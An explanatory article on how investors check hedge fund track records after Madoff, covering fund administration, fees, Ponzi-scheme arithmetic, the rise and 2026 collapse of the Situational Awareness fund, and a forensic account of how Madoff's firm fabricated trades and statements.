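# Raising managed money on a trading record, and how investors check such records since Madoff

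## What managed money is and who holds and checks it

Managed money is money that one person or firm invests on behalf of others. The manager decides what to buy and sell and charges a fee, while the investors receive the gains and bear the losses. Pension funds, endowments, insurers and wealthy families hand money to managers. So do funds of funds, which collect money from their own investors, spread it across several other funds and charge for choosing them. An institution or adviser that chooses managers is an *allocator*. A manager's *assets under management* are the total value of what the manager invests for other people.

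A manager who wants more of that money shows a *track record*, the series of past returns. Bernard Madoff, a New York broker and former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, raised money for decades on returns he had made up, until his arrest in December 2008. Allocators have since paid more attention to how a firm runs its back office. *From black box to open book*, a 2012 report by the accounting firm PwC, draws on interviews at about 40 hedge fund managers, investors and service providers. It cites a Goldman Sachs survey from the same year in which investors for the first time ranked sound operations as highly as the track record.

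Hedge funds are private pools of money that may borrow, bet on falling prices and trade almost anything. They held a record $5.64 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund assets edge to record $5.64tn* (2026). Outsiders have unusually little information by which to judge them. According to the *Investor Bulletin* on hedge funds from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of investment managers, hedge funds need not follow any standard method when calculating their performance, whereas mutual funds, which anyone can buy, must follow federal rules when calculating the performance they advertise.

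### How a private fund works

A hedge fund is usually a partnership or an offshore company with no staff of its own. Investors subscribe by sending the fund money in return for partnership interests or shares. A separate firm, the manager, trades on the fund's behalf.

Other firms hold the fund's property. A *prime broker*, typically part of a large bank, executes the fund's trades, lends to it and often holds its positions. A *custodian* is the bank or broker that holds the cash and securities. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that a hedge fund's brokers often act as its custodian, though some funds use an independent one. PwC found that independent custodians became more popular in 2011 because managers worried that a prime broker might fail.

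An *administrator* keeps the fund's books and calculates its *net asset value* (NAV), the value of the fund's assets minus its debts. Reported returns come from changes in NAV. An auditor examines the fund's financial statements once a year. HFR's *Hedge Fund Launches, Liquidations Rise to Begin Volatile 2026* (2026) ranks Goldman Sachs, UBS, JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley as the top prime brokers, and SS&C GlobeOp, Citco and State Street as the top administrators. Many honest small funds use lesser-known firms, but an investor who doesn't recognize a name has reason to check that the firm exists.

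The Hedge Fund Journal's *Implications for hedge funds in 2009* (2009) describes this separation of trading, bookkeeping and custody as typical of the industry and as a defence against fraud. To fake a result in a fully separated fund, a manager has to deceive or corrupt several firms at once. Madoff did not face that obstacle because he held his clients' assets himself.

Getting money out takes longer than putting it in. Hedge funds commonly let investors redeem only monthly, quarterly or annually, and often impose an initial lock-up of a year or more. These limits make sense when a fund owns things that are slow to sell, but they also mean that an investor who has doubts cannot quickly test them by asking for the money back.

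### One month's return, from trade to statement

For example, a fund might start June with a NAV of $1 billion and make $15 million on its trades that month. It charges a management fee of 2% a year and a performance fee of 20% of profits.

The manager sends orders to brokers and enters each trade in a trade blotter, the fund's running list of transactions. A dishonest manager can enter a trade that never happened or leave out one that lost money. The blotter will then differ from the prime broker's records, but the deception will go undetected until somebody compares the two.

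The administrator makes that comparison. According to its list of services, the fund administration firm IQ-EQ imports transactions from the blotter, enters cash movements, values the portfolio from independent pricing sources, and reconciles cash and positions to the prime broker's or custodian's reports. A manager who forwards the broker's reports to the administrator can forge them to match a false blotter exactly, but would need an accomplice at the bank to alter reports that the administrator takes directly from the prime broker's systems.

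Then the administrator has to price what the fund owns. Anyone can look up the closing price of a listed share on June 30, so a false one would stand out. A private loan or an unusual derivative may have no market price, and the SEC warns that many hedge funds give themselves wide discretion in valuing such assets. Most of PwC's interviewees doubted that administrators could find the right inputs for hard-to-value investments on their own. One manager told the firm that "we have to direct them to the sources of pricing". If the June fund owns $50 million of private loans and the manager marks them up by 10%, the markup supplies $5 million of the month's $15 million profit. Quite possibly nobody objects until the audit, or until the fund tries to sell the loans.

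Once the portfolio is valued, the administrator deducts the fees. One month's management fee is about $1.67 million. That leaves $13.33 million of profit, and the performance fee is 20% of that, or $2.67 million. Ignoring other costs, NAV rises by $10.67 million and the fund reports a return of 1.07% for June. A manager can cheat at this step by taking too much. In a case against GEI Financial Services, the SEC alleged that a manager withdrew fees on a calculation quite different from the one he had described to investors. An administrator working from the fund's documents should catch this, and an investor could catch it by redoing the arithmetic.

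Finally, a pension fund that had $5 million in the fund receives a statement showing about $5,053,000. If the manager sends the statement, he can make it show anything, which he cannot do if the administrator sends it directly to the investor. In its case against Lion Capital Management, the SEC alleged that a manager took more than $550,000 from a retired schoolteacher who considered him a close family friend. He allegedly spent it on his mortgage, office rent and staff, and gave her statements showing gains that did not exist. The SEC advises investors to ask a fund's service providers whether what the manager says is accurate.

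The auditor is the last to check a fund's figures. O'Reilly's *Fund Administrator* describes administrators as the bridge between the day a manager receives money and the completion of the annual audit. A false profit in June may therefore go unaudited until the following spring. Many audits verify that the assets exist, so such an audit is a serious obstacle to a wholly invented portfolio, and late accounts are a bad sign. In the *Gerasimowicz* case, the SEC's enforcement staff alleged that a manager had put most of a supposedly diversified share fund into a private business owned by his affiliated company. The audited statements reached investors months late, if at all. Freshfields' *Form ADV Update Annual Update* (2025) explains that US advisers must answer questions about each private fund's auditor on Form ADV, their public registration form. An investor can look up the answers and then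 call the auditor.

These checks should give an investor some comfort, but the manager usually chooses who carries them out. Benner (2011), in *Pulling the veil on the veil pullers*, told investors to reconsider their belief that administrators' reports were independent. PwC found that many larger managers kept a parallel set of books, partly because they lacked confidence in the administrator's handling of complex trades. It added that in certain areas the administrator may be copying the manager. An administrator's NAV is good evidence for listed shares held at a large prime broker, but for assets that only the manager knows how to price, it may confirm little more than that the figures were added correctly. PwC is an auditor and has an interest in the reputation of audits, but it also reported that investors were frustrated by how little they could learn about the audit process.

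### Control without ownership

The investors own the fund, and the fund owns the assets. The manager owns neither, apart from any money it has invested itself, but can move both cash and securities. According to the accounting firm RSM, a private equity fund's general partner, which runs the partnership, can transfer the assets without the consent of the limited partners, who are the investors. US rules are therefore likely to treat the general partner as having custody, even when a bank holds the assets. The SEC says much the same of hedge fund managers and adds that they can misuse this authority.

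What the manager does own is the fee. The SEC gives the usual terms as 1% to 2% of assets a year plus 20% of profits. Suppose the $1 billion fund charges 2% and 20% and makes 15% in a year before fees:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Gross profit (15% of $1 billion) | 150 |
| Management fee (2% of $1 billion) | 20 |
| Profit after the management fee | 130 |
| Performance fee (20% of $130 million) | 26 |
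| Total fees | 46 |
| Left for investors | 104 |

The manager directs $1 billion and earns $46 million, from which it must pay its staff and other costs. The investors earn 10.4%. Many funds now charge less. HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Launches Fell to an Estimated 100 in the Second Quarter* (2026), using HFR's data, gives industry averages of 1.32% for the management fee and 15.74% for the performance fee. At those rates, the manager would earn about $35 million in the same year.

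Both fees matter to anyone checking a record. The management fee depends on the fund's size, so a manager who uses one good year to raise a second billion dollars collects another $20 million a year before making any profit on it. The performance fee depends on *reported* profit, so if the portfolio made nothing and the manager reported 15%, the fund would still pay $26 million in performance fees out of investors' capital.

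### Separately managed accounts

A large client can hire a manager without handing over its assets. In a *separately managed account*, the client keeps its cash and securities in its own name at a custodian it chose, and signs a limited authority that lets the manager trade but not withdraw. The SEC collects separate information on these accounts through Form ADV.

In the June example, a client with its own account could see each trade in its custodian's records and compare the manager's reported return with the balance at the bank. It could also end the arrangement by cancelling the manager's authority, without waiting in a redemption queue. The manager can still lose the money through bad trades, run up commissions, or give the better trades to other clients, so the account protects against theft and false statements but does little about poor judgement. It also takes the client more work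 than buying into a pool, and managers tend to offer it only for large sums.

An account protects an investor only if the custodian is independent. Madoff's direct clients, for example, had opened trading accounts rather than bought shares in a fund, according to The Hedge Fund Journal.

### Three questions about any record

Anyone judging a trading record has to ask whether the returns are real, whether they show skill, and whether the assets exist and are safe. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

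A manager may have earned every dollar in the record by borrowing heavily in a rising market, which makes the returns real but weak evidence of skill. A fund may own exactly the loans it lists, held safely at a reputable bank, and still report false returns because the manager overvalues them. A skilled manager with an honest ten-year record still has the authority to move the money. Broker records and prices help show whether the returns are real, a long run of returns set against the risks taken helps show whether the manager is skilled, and confirmation from whoever holds the assets helps show whether they are still there.

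One kind of misconduct can also lead to another. In *SEC v. Alleca*, the SEC alleged that a manager who had promised to invest in other hedge funds instead traded securities himself and lost heavily. It alleged that he then created two more funds and used their investors' money to pay people leaving the first. Investors lost $17 million.

### The arithmetic of a Ponzi scheme

The practice alleged in *Alleca* is called a *Ponzi scheme*, which the SEC's *Ponzi Scheme* entry defines as an investment fraud that pays existing investors with funds collected from new ones. *From Ponzi Schemes to Benign Investment Dynamics* (Parodi, 2026) distinguishes schemes that make fixed periodic payments from schemes that show each client a smoothly growing balance. The second kind uses up the operator's cash more slowly, because the operator pays nothing that year to a client who leaves the "profit" in the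 account.

In a hypothetical scheme of this kind, the operator reports returns of 10% a year but invests nothing. The scheme receives $100 million in new deposits at the start of each year, and clients withdraw a fifth of the balances on their statements at the end. The operator steals nothing, which is unlikely in practice.

| Year | New deposits ($m) | Withdrawals ($m) | Cash left ($m) | Balances on statements ($m) |
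|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 22 | 78 | 88 |
| 3 | 100 | 58 | 178 | 234 |
| 6 | 100 | 98 | 220 | 393 |
| 7 | 100 | 108 | 212 | 434 |
| 10 | 100 | 132 | 137 | 529 |
| 13 | 100 | 149 | 6 | 594 |
| 14 | 100 | 153 | 47 short | |

For six years deposits exceed withdrawals, and the scheme's cash grows. But deposits stay flat while withdrawals rise with the invented balances, which keep compounding. Withdrawals overtake deposits in year 7. The scheme then draws on its reserves and fails in year 14. An honest fund that earned 10% would hold assets equal to the last column and could keep paying. For the fraud to keep withdrawals below deposits indefinitely, deposits would have to grow by about 13% a year, which means raising more than $1.1 billion in new money annually after 20 years.

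The scheme ends much sooner if many investors suddenly withdraw their money. Even after year 6, when it has the most money, it holds $220 million against the $393 million it has promised them, or 56 cents on the dollar.

The promised return also affects how long a scheme lasts. With the other assumptions unchanged, a scheme reporting 5% lasts until year 22, while one reporting 20% lasts only until year 9. Charles Ponzi, the Boston promoter after whom the fraud is named, offered 50% in 90 days. His scheme collapsed in August 1920, about a year after he had the idea. In *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes*, Artzrouni (2009) fitted a model to Ponzi's scheme. The model shows when such a fund stays solvent, given the promised return, the actual return and the rates of deposit and withdrawal.

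*A Model of Charles Ponzi* (Barlevy and Xavier, 2025) also predicts that frauds with lower promised returns tend to last longer, and it explains why people invest near the end. In the model, investors know that the operator may be an impostor. Early investors are sceptical, but expect later money to cover them if the scheme is a fraud. The last investors have no such cover, but they join because an operator who has paid everyone for so long is probably genuine. Their reasoning is sensible, but it makes a long record of prompt payment weak evidence that the assets exist. In the table, every client who asks for money in the first 13 years gets it in full.

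## How quickly a new manager can raise money on a genuine record

An honest new manager faces a circular problem. Allocators want a fund that is large enough to pay its staff and absorb their money, but it can only grow that large by attracting allocators. Good returns help, as do a longer record, a well-known founder and early backers whom other investors recognize.

### What allocators ask for

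The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a hedge fund trade body, asks investors every two years how long a record they want from a new manager. Its *Emerging Manager Survey 2026* (2026) covers 50 investors and 180 managers with up to $1 billion each. The investors wanted an average record of 1.27 years, down from 1.52 in 2024. About 54% would consider a fund with less than a year of history, and only 12% wanted more than three years. A year of returns reveals little about skill, so these investors must be relying largely on other things. AIMA suggests this is true of funds of funds, the group most willing to consider very new managers.

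However, all 50 investors already back newer managers, and they may consider a fund without investing in it. Knab (2026) reports in *Hedge fund assets hold at record $5.64 trillion* that hedge funds took in $34.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that the biggest firms received almost all of it. Still, 561 new funds opened in 2025, the most since 2021, and another 266 opened in the first half of 2026, according to the HFR data in *Hedge Fund Launches Fell to an Estimated 100 in the Second Quarter*.

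Investors also look for a minimum fund size, which averaged $94 million, down from $151 million in 2022, according to AIMA's *Emerging managers secure earlier investor backing by raising their institutional game* (2026). Managers said they needed $82.9 million to break even. That figure has shown little clear trend. It was $70.1 million in 2024 and about $86 million in a 2017 survey described in Patron's *Smaller hedge fund firms are doing well* (2017). At the average management fee of 1.43%, a fund at break-even collects about $1.2 million a year before any performance fee, enough to pay only a small staff.

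Raising money is slow even for managers who succeed. An emerging manager takes an average of 7.5 months to close an investment, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Emerging Hedge Funds Finding Their Footing Earlier*. AIMA found that 28% of funds more than five years old still managed less than $100 million, down from 56% two years earlier. Some of that drop may come from a change in the survey, which began to include larger firms in 2026.

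A manager can skip much of this with a seed investor, who puts in a large sum at the start, usually in return for a share of the fees. The law firm Seward & Kissel found that seed investments in 2025 frequently exceeded $100 million, so a single backer could give a fund more than it needs to break even on its first day. It also found that about a third of the new managers it studied opened only a US fund, often to build a record before approaching offshore and tax-exempt investors.

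### What inflows add to returns

Academic research on older data also found that good returns attract new money. Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach (2016), in *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers*, estimated how much a manager gains from a good return through later fees on the new money it attracts. For the average fund, this gain was at least 1.4 times the direct reward from performance fees and the manager's own stake. Inflows to younger funds responded more strongly to returns.

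Investors may have good reason to invest early. Aggarwal and Jorion (2010), in *The Performance of Emerging Hedge Funds and Managers*, found that funds did best in their first two or three years, and that annual performance fell by about 0.4 percentage points with each further year of age. They corrected for the fact that funds tend to join databases only after a good start, which otherwise makes young funds look much better than they are.

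To see how much inflows matter, suppose a fund opens with $50 million and returns 15% a year after fees. In one case, nobody adds or withdraws money. In the other, investors add money at the end of each year equal to 20% of the fund's assets at the start of that year.

| End of year | Returns alone ($m) | Returns plus inflows ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 58 | 68 |
| 3 | 76 | 123 |
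| 5 | 101 | 224 |
| 10 | 202 | 1,005 |

With inflows, the fund passes AIMA's break-even size in year 2 and reaches $1 billion in a decade. With returns alone, it would pass break-even in year 4 and take more than 21 years to reach $1 billion. The trading record is the same in both cases, but by year 10 the fund with inflows collects about $14 million a year in management fees at the average rate, compared with $3 million for the fund without them. Investors put in $596 million of the larger fund's $1,005 million, so assets under management are a poor guide to how much a manager has made for them.

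### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher with no record as an investor, raised money far faster than this. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI would match human intelligence much sooner than most people expected. That year he also launched a hedge fund of the same name to buy shares in companies that would benefit.

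He had to rely on his essay and the people he knew instead. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into a hedge fund*, lists the early backers: Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, puts the starting capital from this group and others at roughly $225 million, nearly three times AIMA's break-even size.

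A private fund in the US normally has to file a notice called Form D within 15 days of its first sale, according to the SEC. Situational Awareness Partners LP (2025), the firm's main fund, reported in a December 2025 filing that its first sale was on November 1, 2024 and that its minimum investment was $5 million. The blogger kiankyars (2026) collected the filings up to March 2026 in *Situational Awareness LP*, and the fund filed again in September 2026.

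| Filing | Total sold ($m) | Investors | Added since previous filing ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 0 | 0 | |
| September 2025 | 998 | 65 | 998 |
| December 2025 | 1,026 | 66 | 28 |
| March 2026 | 1,762 | 93 | 737 |
| September 2026 | 4,350 | 135 | about 2,590 |

The total on Form D counts subscriptions without subtracting withdrawals, so an investor who put in $10 million and later took it all out would still add $10 million to the total. It also excludes gains and losses. The form doesn't give the date of each subscription, so the last $2.6 billion could have arrived at any time between the March and September filings.

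Other published figures can mislead in the opposite direction. Large managers must disclose their US-listed holdings each quarter on Form 13F, and the fund's total there rose from $255 million to $5.5 billion during 2025. That increase includes new money, so it doesn't measure the fund's return. The total also values options as if the fund owned the underlying shares. At the end of 2025 the fund held options to buy 10.8 million shares of the data-center company CoreWeave. The filing values them at $774 million, the same price per share as the CoreWeave stock the fund owned, although the options would normally have cost much less.

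The first $225 million or so of the $4.35 billion came before the fund had a record, so it must have been raised on reputation and connections. The record therefore accounts for at most about $4.1 billion, and probably a good deal less. By September 2025, after ten months of trading, the fund had raised nearly $1 billion. Its 47% gain after fees in the first half of that year surely helped. But according to kiankyars, its first audit covered November 2024 to December 2025, so the investors who supplied that first billion had no audited accounts to read.

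Some investors also seem to have invested partly because of Aschenbrenner's ideas. Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor who put in his own money and became an adviser to the fund, told Goldman that he found the essay provocative. He was also impressed that the fund bought when technology shares fell in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model. But a former OpenAI colleague would not have trusted someone so young with no experience of running a fund.

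The pace of subscriptions doesn't show whether reputation or returns attracted the money. Almost nothing came in during the autumn of 2025, just after those excellent results, and then $737 million arrived in about ten weeks. The fund may have been limiting subscriptions for part of that time. It seems that reputation got the fund started and that returns then made the reputation much easier to believe.

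### The July 2026 collapse

The fund had borrowed heavily to buy a small number of AI-related shares. Banks offered to lend it four to five times its capital, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. Barclays turned the firm away because so much of its money was in one sector.

On July 24, 2026, Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fund had returned 439% net in the first half of the year and that it seemed a good time to put in more money. Hedgeweek reports that the letter invited new capital from August 1. AI shares were already falling. The banks issued margin calls, or demands for more collateral against a loan, and the fund sold shares to meet them. On July 30 it sold most of its listed holdings to Citadel, the hedge fund firm run by Ken Griffin, at a discount.

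According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. The first-half return can be calculated from these two figures. Each dollar invested in January had become $1.885 by the end of September. Since the fund kept only 35% of its value in the third quarter, that dollar must have been worth $1.885 ÷ 0.35, or $5.39, at the end of June. That is a gain of 439%, the same figure the July letter reported. This check is worth doing on any record, though a careful fraudster would also make the figures agree.

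The dollar figures are less consistent. NDTV reports that assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion during July, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* puts the earlier size at more than $20 billion. The higher figure may include assets bought with borrowed money. On either figure, most of the fund's size came from gains and borrowing, since the $4.35 billion of subscriptions would be less than a quarter of $20 billion even if all of it had arrived before July.

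The 88.5% gain also applied to very few investors. Someone who invested $1 million in January had $1.885 million at the end of September. Someone who invested the same amount on July 1, attracted by the fund's best half-year, had $350,000. The last $2.6 billion shrank to about $900 million if it all came in on July 1, but missed the crash entirely if it came in on August 1. Part of the 88.5% was also an estimate, because the fund held a stake of about $5 billion in Anthropic, an AI company whose shares did not yet trade publicly.

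Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that the fund's six-month gain was evidence of too much borrowing rather than skill. He supposes, generously, that an AI portfolio earns 40% a year more than cash, with volatility of 50%. Under the Kelly rule, which gives the amount of borrowing that makes a portfolio compound fastest, the fund would hold $1.60 of shares for each dollar of capital. It could then expect to grow by about 17% every six months, and would gain 439% in six months less than once in a century.

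More borrowing makes that result much less rare. Stanciuc reports leverage of roughly four to one. On Brown's assumptions, and if returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a fund with $4 of shares per dollar of capital has about a 9% chance of gaining at least 439% in six months. It would typically lose about 18%. A manager with no edge would still have about a 3% chance of such a gain. If all 561 funds launched in 2025 had gambled this way without any skill, around 16 could have shown investors a half-year like that.

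The fund's leverage is uncertain, and four to one across the whole fund is hard to reconcile with the reported assets. At two to one, the chance falls to about 1.5%, even with Brown's generous edge. So the return doesn't prove that Aschenbrenner lacked skill, and he may yet be right about AI. But an allocator who saw the 439% return should have asked about the borrowing before seeking to invest more.

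After the collapse, the firm still managed more than $10 billion in November 2026. Hedgeweek reports that Aschenbrenner was considering raising outside capital in 2027 and had discussed borrowing again. He was also looking for a chief risk officer.

### Slower growth and larger launches

Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund firm that builds its trading models with AI, grew at a more ordinary pace. Richard Craib founded it in 2015. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports that it managed about $540 million in late 2025, ten years after its founding, and more than $900 million a year later. It took about eleven years to approach the sum that Situational Awareness raised in ten months. Without new money, Numerai would have needed a return of roughly 67% to grow that much in the last year, so inflows probably supplied a good part of the increase.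 The firm plans to stop accepting new investors in its main fund at $1 billion. Managers often set such limits because larger trades move prices against them.

Established traders can start with far more. Xantium, a team inside the hedge fund firm Tudor, expects to become independent in early 2027 with $9 billion, which Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* calls a record. The previous record was $8.4 billion, set when Systematica separated from BlueCrest in 2015. Unlike Numerai, both firms came out of a larger company where their traders had worked for years, so investors had a longer history to examine and another firm to ask about it.

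## How Madoff invented returns and kept them plausible

Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities contained two businesses. One, which staff called House 5, was a genuine broker that traded with its own money and carried out orders for banks and other brokers. The other, House 17, managed money for clients. At the end of 2007 it had about 4,900 active accounts, with statements totaling roughly $74 billion, but it had bought almost none of the securities listed on them.

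Much of what is known about House 17 comes from the firm's liquidation. A court appointed Irving Picard as trustee to recover money for customers, and his lawyers hired a forensic accountant, Bruce Dubinsky. He restored a working copy of House 17's computer system from backup tapes and compared client records going back to the 1970s with market and clearing-house data (Dubinsky 2024, *Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky*). Dubinsky worked for one side in a long legal fight, at $1,350 an hour, but most of the evidence is documents and arithmetic that the other side can check, and several former employees have confessed to the same conduct.

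### Convertible arbitrage, calculated backwards

Until the early 1990s, most client statements showed a strategy called *convertible arbitrage*. The owner of a convertible bond or preferred share receives a fixed income and can exchange the security for a set number of the company's ordinary shares. When the convertible is cheap compared with those shares, an arbitrageur buys it and sells the shares short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. The short sale makes money if the shares fall, and if they rise, the convertible's gain makes up for much of the loss on the short sale.

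David Kugel traded this way for House 5 and helped House 17 fake such trades. He pleaded guilty in 2011 and testified that about once a week House 17 asked him for trades of a given size and percentage return. He supplied past prices that would have produced that return. House 17 kept about 1,100 index cards listing convertible securities, their conversion terms and the dates it could use. Its staff then worked through about eleven steps by hand with an adding machine.

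Dubinsky matched one of the machine's paper tapes to a retirement plan's statement for August 1983. The target was 2.5% a month. The plan would appear to have bought 5,028 preferred shares in Flagship Banks at $38.50, for $193,578. The instructions were to multiply this sum by the monthly return, divide by four, and multiply by the number of weeks the deal would last. The profit on the tape implies six weeks:

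$193,578 × 2.5% ÷ 4 × 6 = $7,259.18

The preferred shares converted into 6,487 ordinary shares. To make the required profit, the plan had to have sold them for $200,837.18, or $30.96 each. Share prices moved in eighths of a dollar at the time, so nobody could have sold at $30.96. The staff split the sale into 4,250 shares at $31 and 2,237 at $30.875. With another $19.45 for a fraction of a share, the statement showed a profit of $7,258.83, 35 cents short of the target.

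House 17 later computerized the method. An operator entered a security, some dates and a range of prices, and the program displayed the available returns, such as 3.75%, 3% or 2.5%. The operator picked one and chose the accounts that would receive it. The program then produced the trade confirmations, the blotter and the client ledgers.

### The split-strike conversion

In 1992 the SEC took action against Avellino & Bienes, an accounting firm turned investment business that had placed hundreds of millions of dollars with Madoff. Many of its investors then opened accounts with him directly, and House 17 moved most clients to a new strategy. Madoff later told a client that opportunities in convertible arbitrage had declined. But companies were issuing more convertible securities than before.

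The new strategy was the *split-strike conversion*. Madoff said he bought a basket of shares chosen to follow the S&P 100, an index of 100 large US companies. He said he also bought put options on the index, which pay out if the index falls below a set level, and sold call options, which cost the seller money if the index rises above a set level. The money from selling the calls helps pay for the puts. Traders call this arrangement a collar, and many investors use it honestly.

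Suppose the index stands at 500 and a client owns a $500,000 basket that follows it exactly. Each option contract covers 100 times the index, so the client needs ten puts and ten calls. The puts pay out below 490 and cost $7,000. The calls cost the client money above 510 and bring in $7,000. Ignoring dividends and trading costs, the client's position when the options expire is:

| Index at expiry | Shares ($) | Puts ($) | Calls ($) | Total ($) |
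|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | −50,000 | +40,000 | 0 | −10,000 |
| 490 | −10,000 | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 505 | +5,000 | 0 | 0 | +5,000 |
| 510 | +10,000 | 0 | 0 | +10,000 |
| 550 | +50,000 | 0 | −40,000 | +10,000 |

The client cannot lose or gain more than 2%, and when the index is between 490 and 510, the position moves exactly as the index does. So a collar prevents large losses but not small ones. If the client repeated this trade every month, a 12% year would take about nine months at the maximum gain and three at the maximum loss.

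The average return on Madoff's split-strike accounts ranged from about 10% to 20% a year between 1996 and 2008, with no losing year. The options alone could not explain those returns. Madoff attributed them to his timing in buying the basket, then selling it and moving the money into Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. To accept the strategy, clients had to believe that he could repeatedly tell when the market was about to rise.

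### How House 17 made its statements

Frank DiPascali, who had joined the firm in 1975 straight from high school, ran the split-strike accounts. He pleaded guilty in 2009 and admitted using historical share prices to create the returns Madoff had promised. The staff at House 17 picked the trades after they knew what the market had done, so they did not have to predict it.

The work ran on an AS/400, an IBM computer for small and medium-sized companies. House 5 had about 80 electronic connections for sending orders and matching trades. House 17's computer had no link to an exchange or a clearing house. It received market data from House 5 by file transfer or on a tape that an operator loaded by hand.

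Clients had different return targets, and in December the staff topped up accounts that had fallen behind. They called this "schtupping", from a Yiddish word for pushing. In December 2003 they gave 29 accounts extra option trades. One account had an annualized return of 9.63% in November against a target of 18%. DiPascali had it buy two sets of index options for $6,045 and sell them on New Year's Eve for $21,105, which brought the year's return to 17.73%. Across the 29 accounts, the average annualized return rose from 9% to 21% in a month.

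Another program let the staff call up an old statement, change any line and print it again. The staff also added backdated trades to new statements. One client's statement for March 1998 included trades dated as far back as April 1997. Dubinsky counted 14,749 such trades in 893 accounts between December 1995 and November 2008. A client who had kept the earlier statements could have noticed that many of these trades were missing from them.

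Statements alone would not satisfy anyone who asked for proof, so House 17 invented supporting records too. A real manager buys a million shares through many small orders, and each one leaves a record. In May 2008 the firm's programmers discussed the need to generate about 600,000 random orders covering the previous 16 months. Their program took a total from the client statements, such as 1,039,261 shares of Abbott Laboratories at an average of $48.41, and divided it into random orders of 500 to 10,000 shares at prices within a few cents of the average.

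House 17 also forged reports from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps the official electronic record of the shares each US broker holds. In handwritten notes on a genuine report, someone complained about how hard it was to match the type size. Dubinsky found more than 160 documents made to look like printouts of DTC screens. One showed the firm holding 8,550,017 AT&T shares on November 30, 2006, but the computer file dated from 19 days later. DTC's own records showed the firm holding 4,378.

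### Comparing the claimed trades with the market

Each client saw only a small part of the supposed trading. Once Dubinsky had everyone's statements, he could add up the trades and compare them with outside records. The first three examples below come from Picard (2025), *Trustee's Statement of Material Facts in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*.

| Date | House 17's records | Outside records |
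|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2000 | Bought 2,822,680 AIG shares | 1,692,800 traded in the whole market |
| September 13, 2000 | Traded 17,709,440 GE shares | 7,604,800 traded in the whole market |
| October 31, 2005 | Held 658,342 of one S&P 100 call option | Firm held 20 |
| November 30, 2006 | Held 8,550,017 AT&T shares | Firm held 4,378 |

The options in the third row would have covered about $39 billion of shares. The 20 real options covered about $1.2 million and belonged to House 5.

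Between 2000 and 2008, House 17's claimed share trades exceeded the day's entire market volume 912 times. Its options trades did so in 71% of cases. Nearly 100,000 entries on client statements gave share prices above the day's high or below its low. These entries came from only 496 separate trades, which staff had copied into many accounts. In January 2000, 3,732 of about 4,215 accounts showed trades that settled on a Saturday, an error that could be found without market data.

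House 17's prices were also too good. Dubinsky compared each one with the share's volume-weighted average price that day. By volume, 83% of House 17's purchases were below this average and 72% of its sales were above it. For House 5, which really traded, the figures were 51% and 48%.

The trades do not appear to have happened somewhere else. S&P 100 index options traded only on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, and DTC handled privately negotiated share trades as well as exchange trades. Dubinsky also checked London and Frankfurt, and House 17's claimed trades were too large even with those markets' volume included. The clearing-house records matched House 5's shares and all but about 3% of its options but showed nothing for House 17, so incomplete records don't explain the missing trades. Dubinsky found one small exception, a few trades that a single client had directed and that may have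 gone through House 5.

The bank records are at least as damaging. House 17 kept clients' money mainly in an account at JPMorgan Chase, known from its last digits as the 703 account. Between 1998 and 2008, client statements recorded more than 8,300 dividend payments totaling $4.3 billion, but none of them reached the account. Almost all the money that moved through it was clients' deposits and withdrawals.

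The firm used some of this cash to buy real Treasury bills, which earned interest in outside brokerage accounts. But 71% of the Treasury bills on client statements had maturity dates that matched none of the bills in those accounts. Dubinsky checked the other 4,660 transactions and found 20 with the same purchase and sale dates as a real holding. In all 20, client statements showed more than the firm had bought.

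### When the fraud began

Madoff told the court that, as far as he could remember, the fraud started in the early 1990s. But Kugel said he had helped create fake trades since the early 1970s. DiPascali said he learned of the fraud in the late 1980s or early 1990s, which fits either account. If Madoff's account is right, clients who joined in the 1970s and 1980s saw years of real returns before the false ones started.

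The DTC records that Dubinsky obtained begin in 2002 and the bank statements in 1998, so the best tests can't be applied to earlier years, for which he relied on published prices and volumes. In a sample of months from 1979 to 1992, 407 of 432 convertible trades exceeded the day's market volume, and in 41% of cases the security had not traded at all. In February 1992, House 17 claimed to have bought $61 million of a bond issue when only $53.2 million existed. In 1980 the staff overlooked a share split and credited a client with 12,938 shares of Cooper Industries instead of 25,876, a mistake that a company converting real securities would not have made.

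This and the adding-machine tape from 1983 make Madoff's date very hard to believe. The trustee had some interest in an early date, but Kugel had little reason to confess to an extra twenty years of fraud. Dubinsky's documents go back only to the 1970s, so they don't show whether Madoff ever invested clients' money honestly.

### Why clients believed the record

Madoff's reported returns were attractive but not spectacular, and far lower than those Charles Ponzi had offered. Picard puts them at 10% to 12% in most years, while the S&P 100 gained as much as 31% in its best year. Madoff's returns were far too steady for a strategy tied to the share market, but many clients wanted that steadiness.

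Madoff also had a real brokerage, House 5, that people could look at. Its main order system handled about 400,000 trades a day. But its apparent success was partly false, because Madoff moved clients' money into it and recorded the money as trading revenue. House 5 was losing money by the middle of 2002, and Dubinsky concluded that it could not have continued beyond that year without the clients' money.

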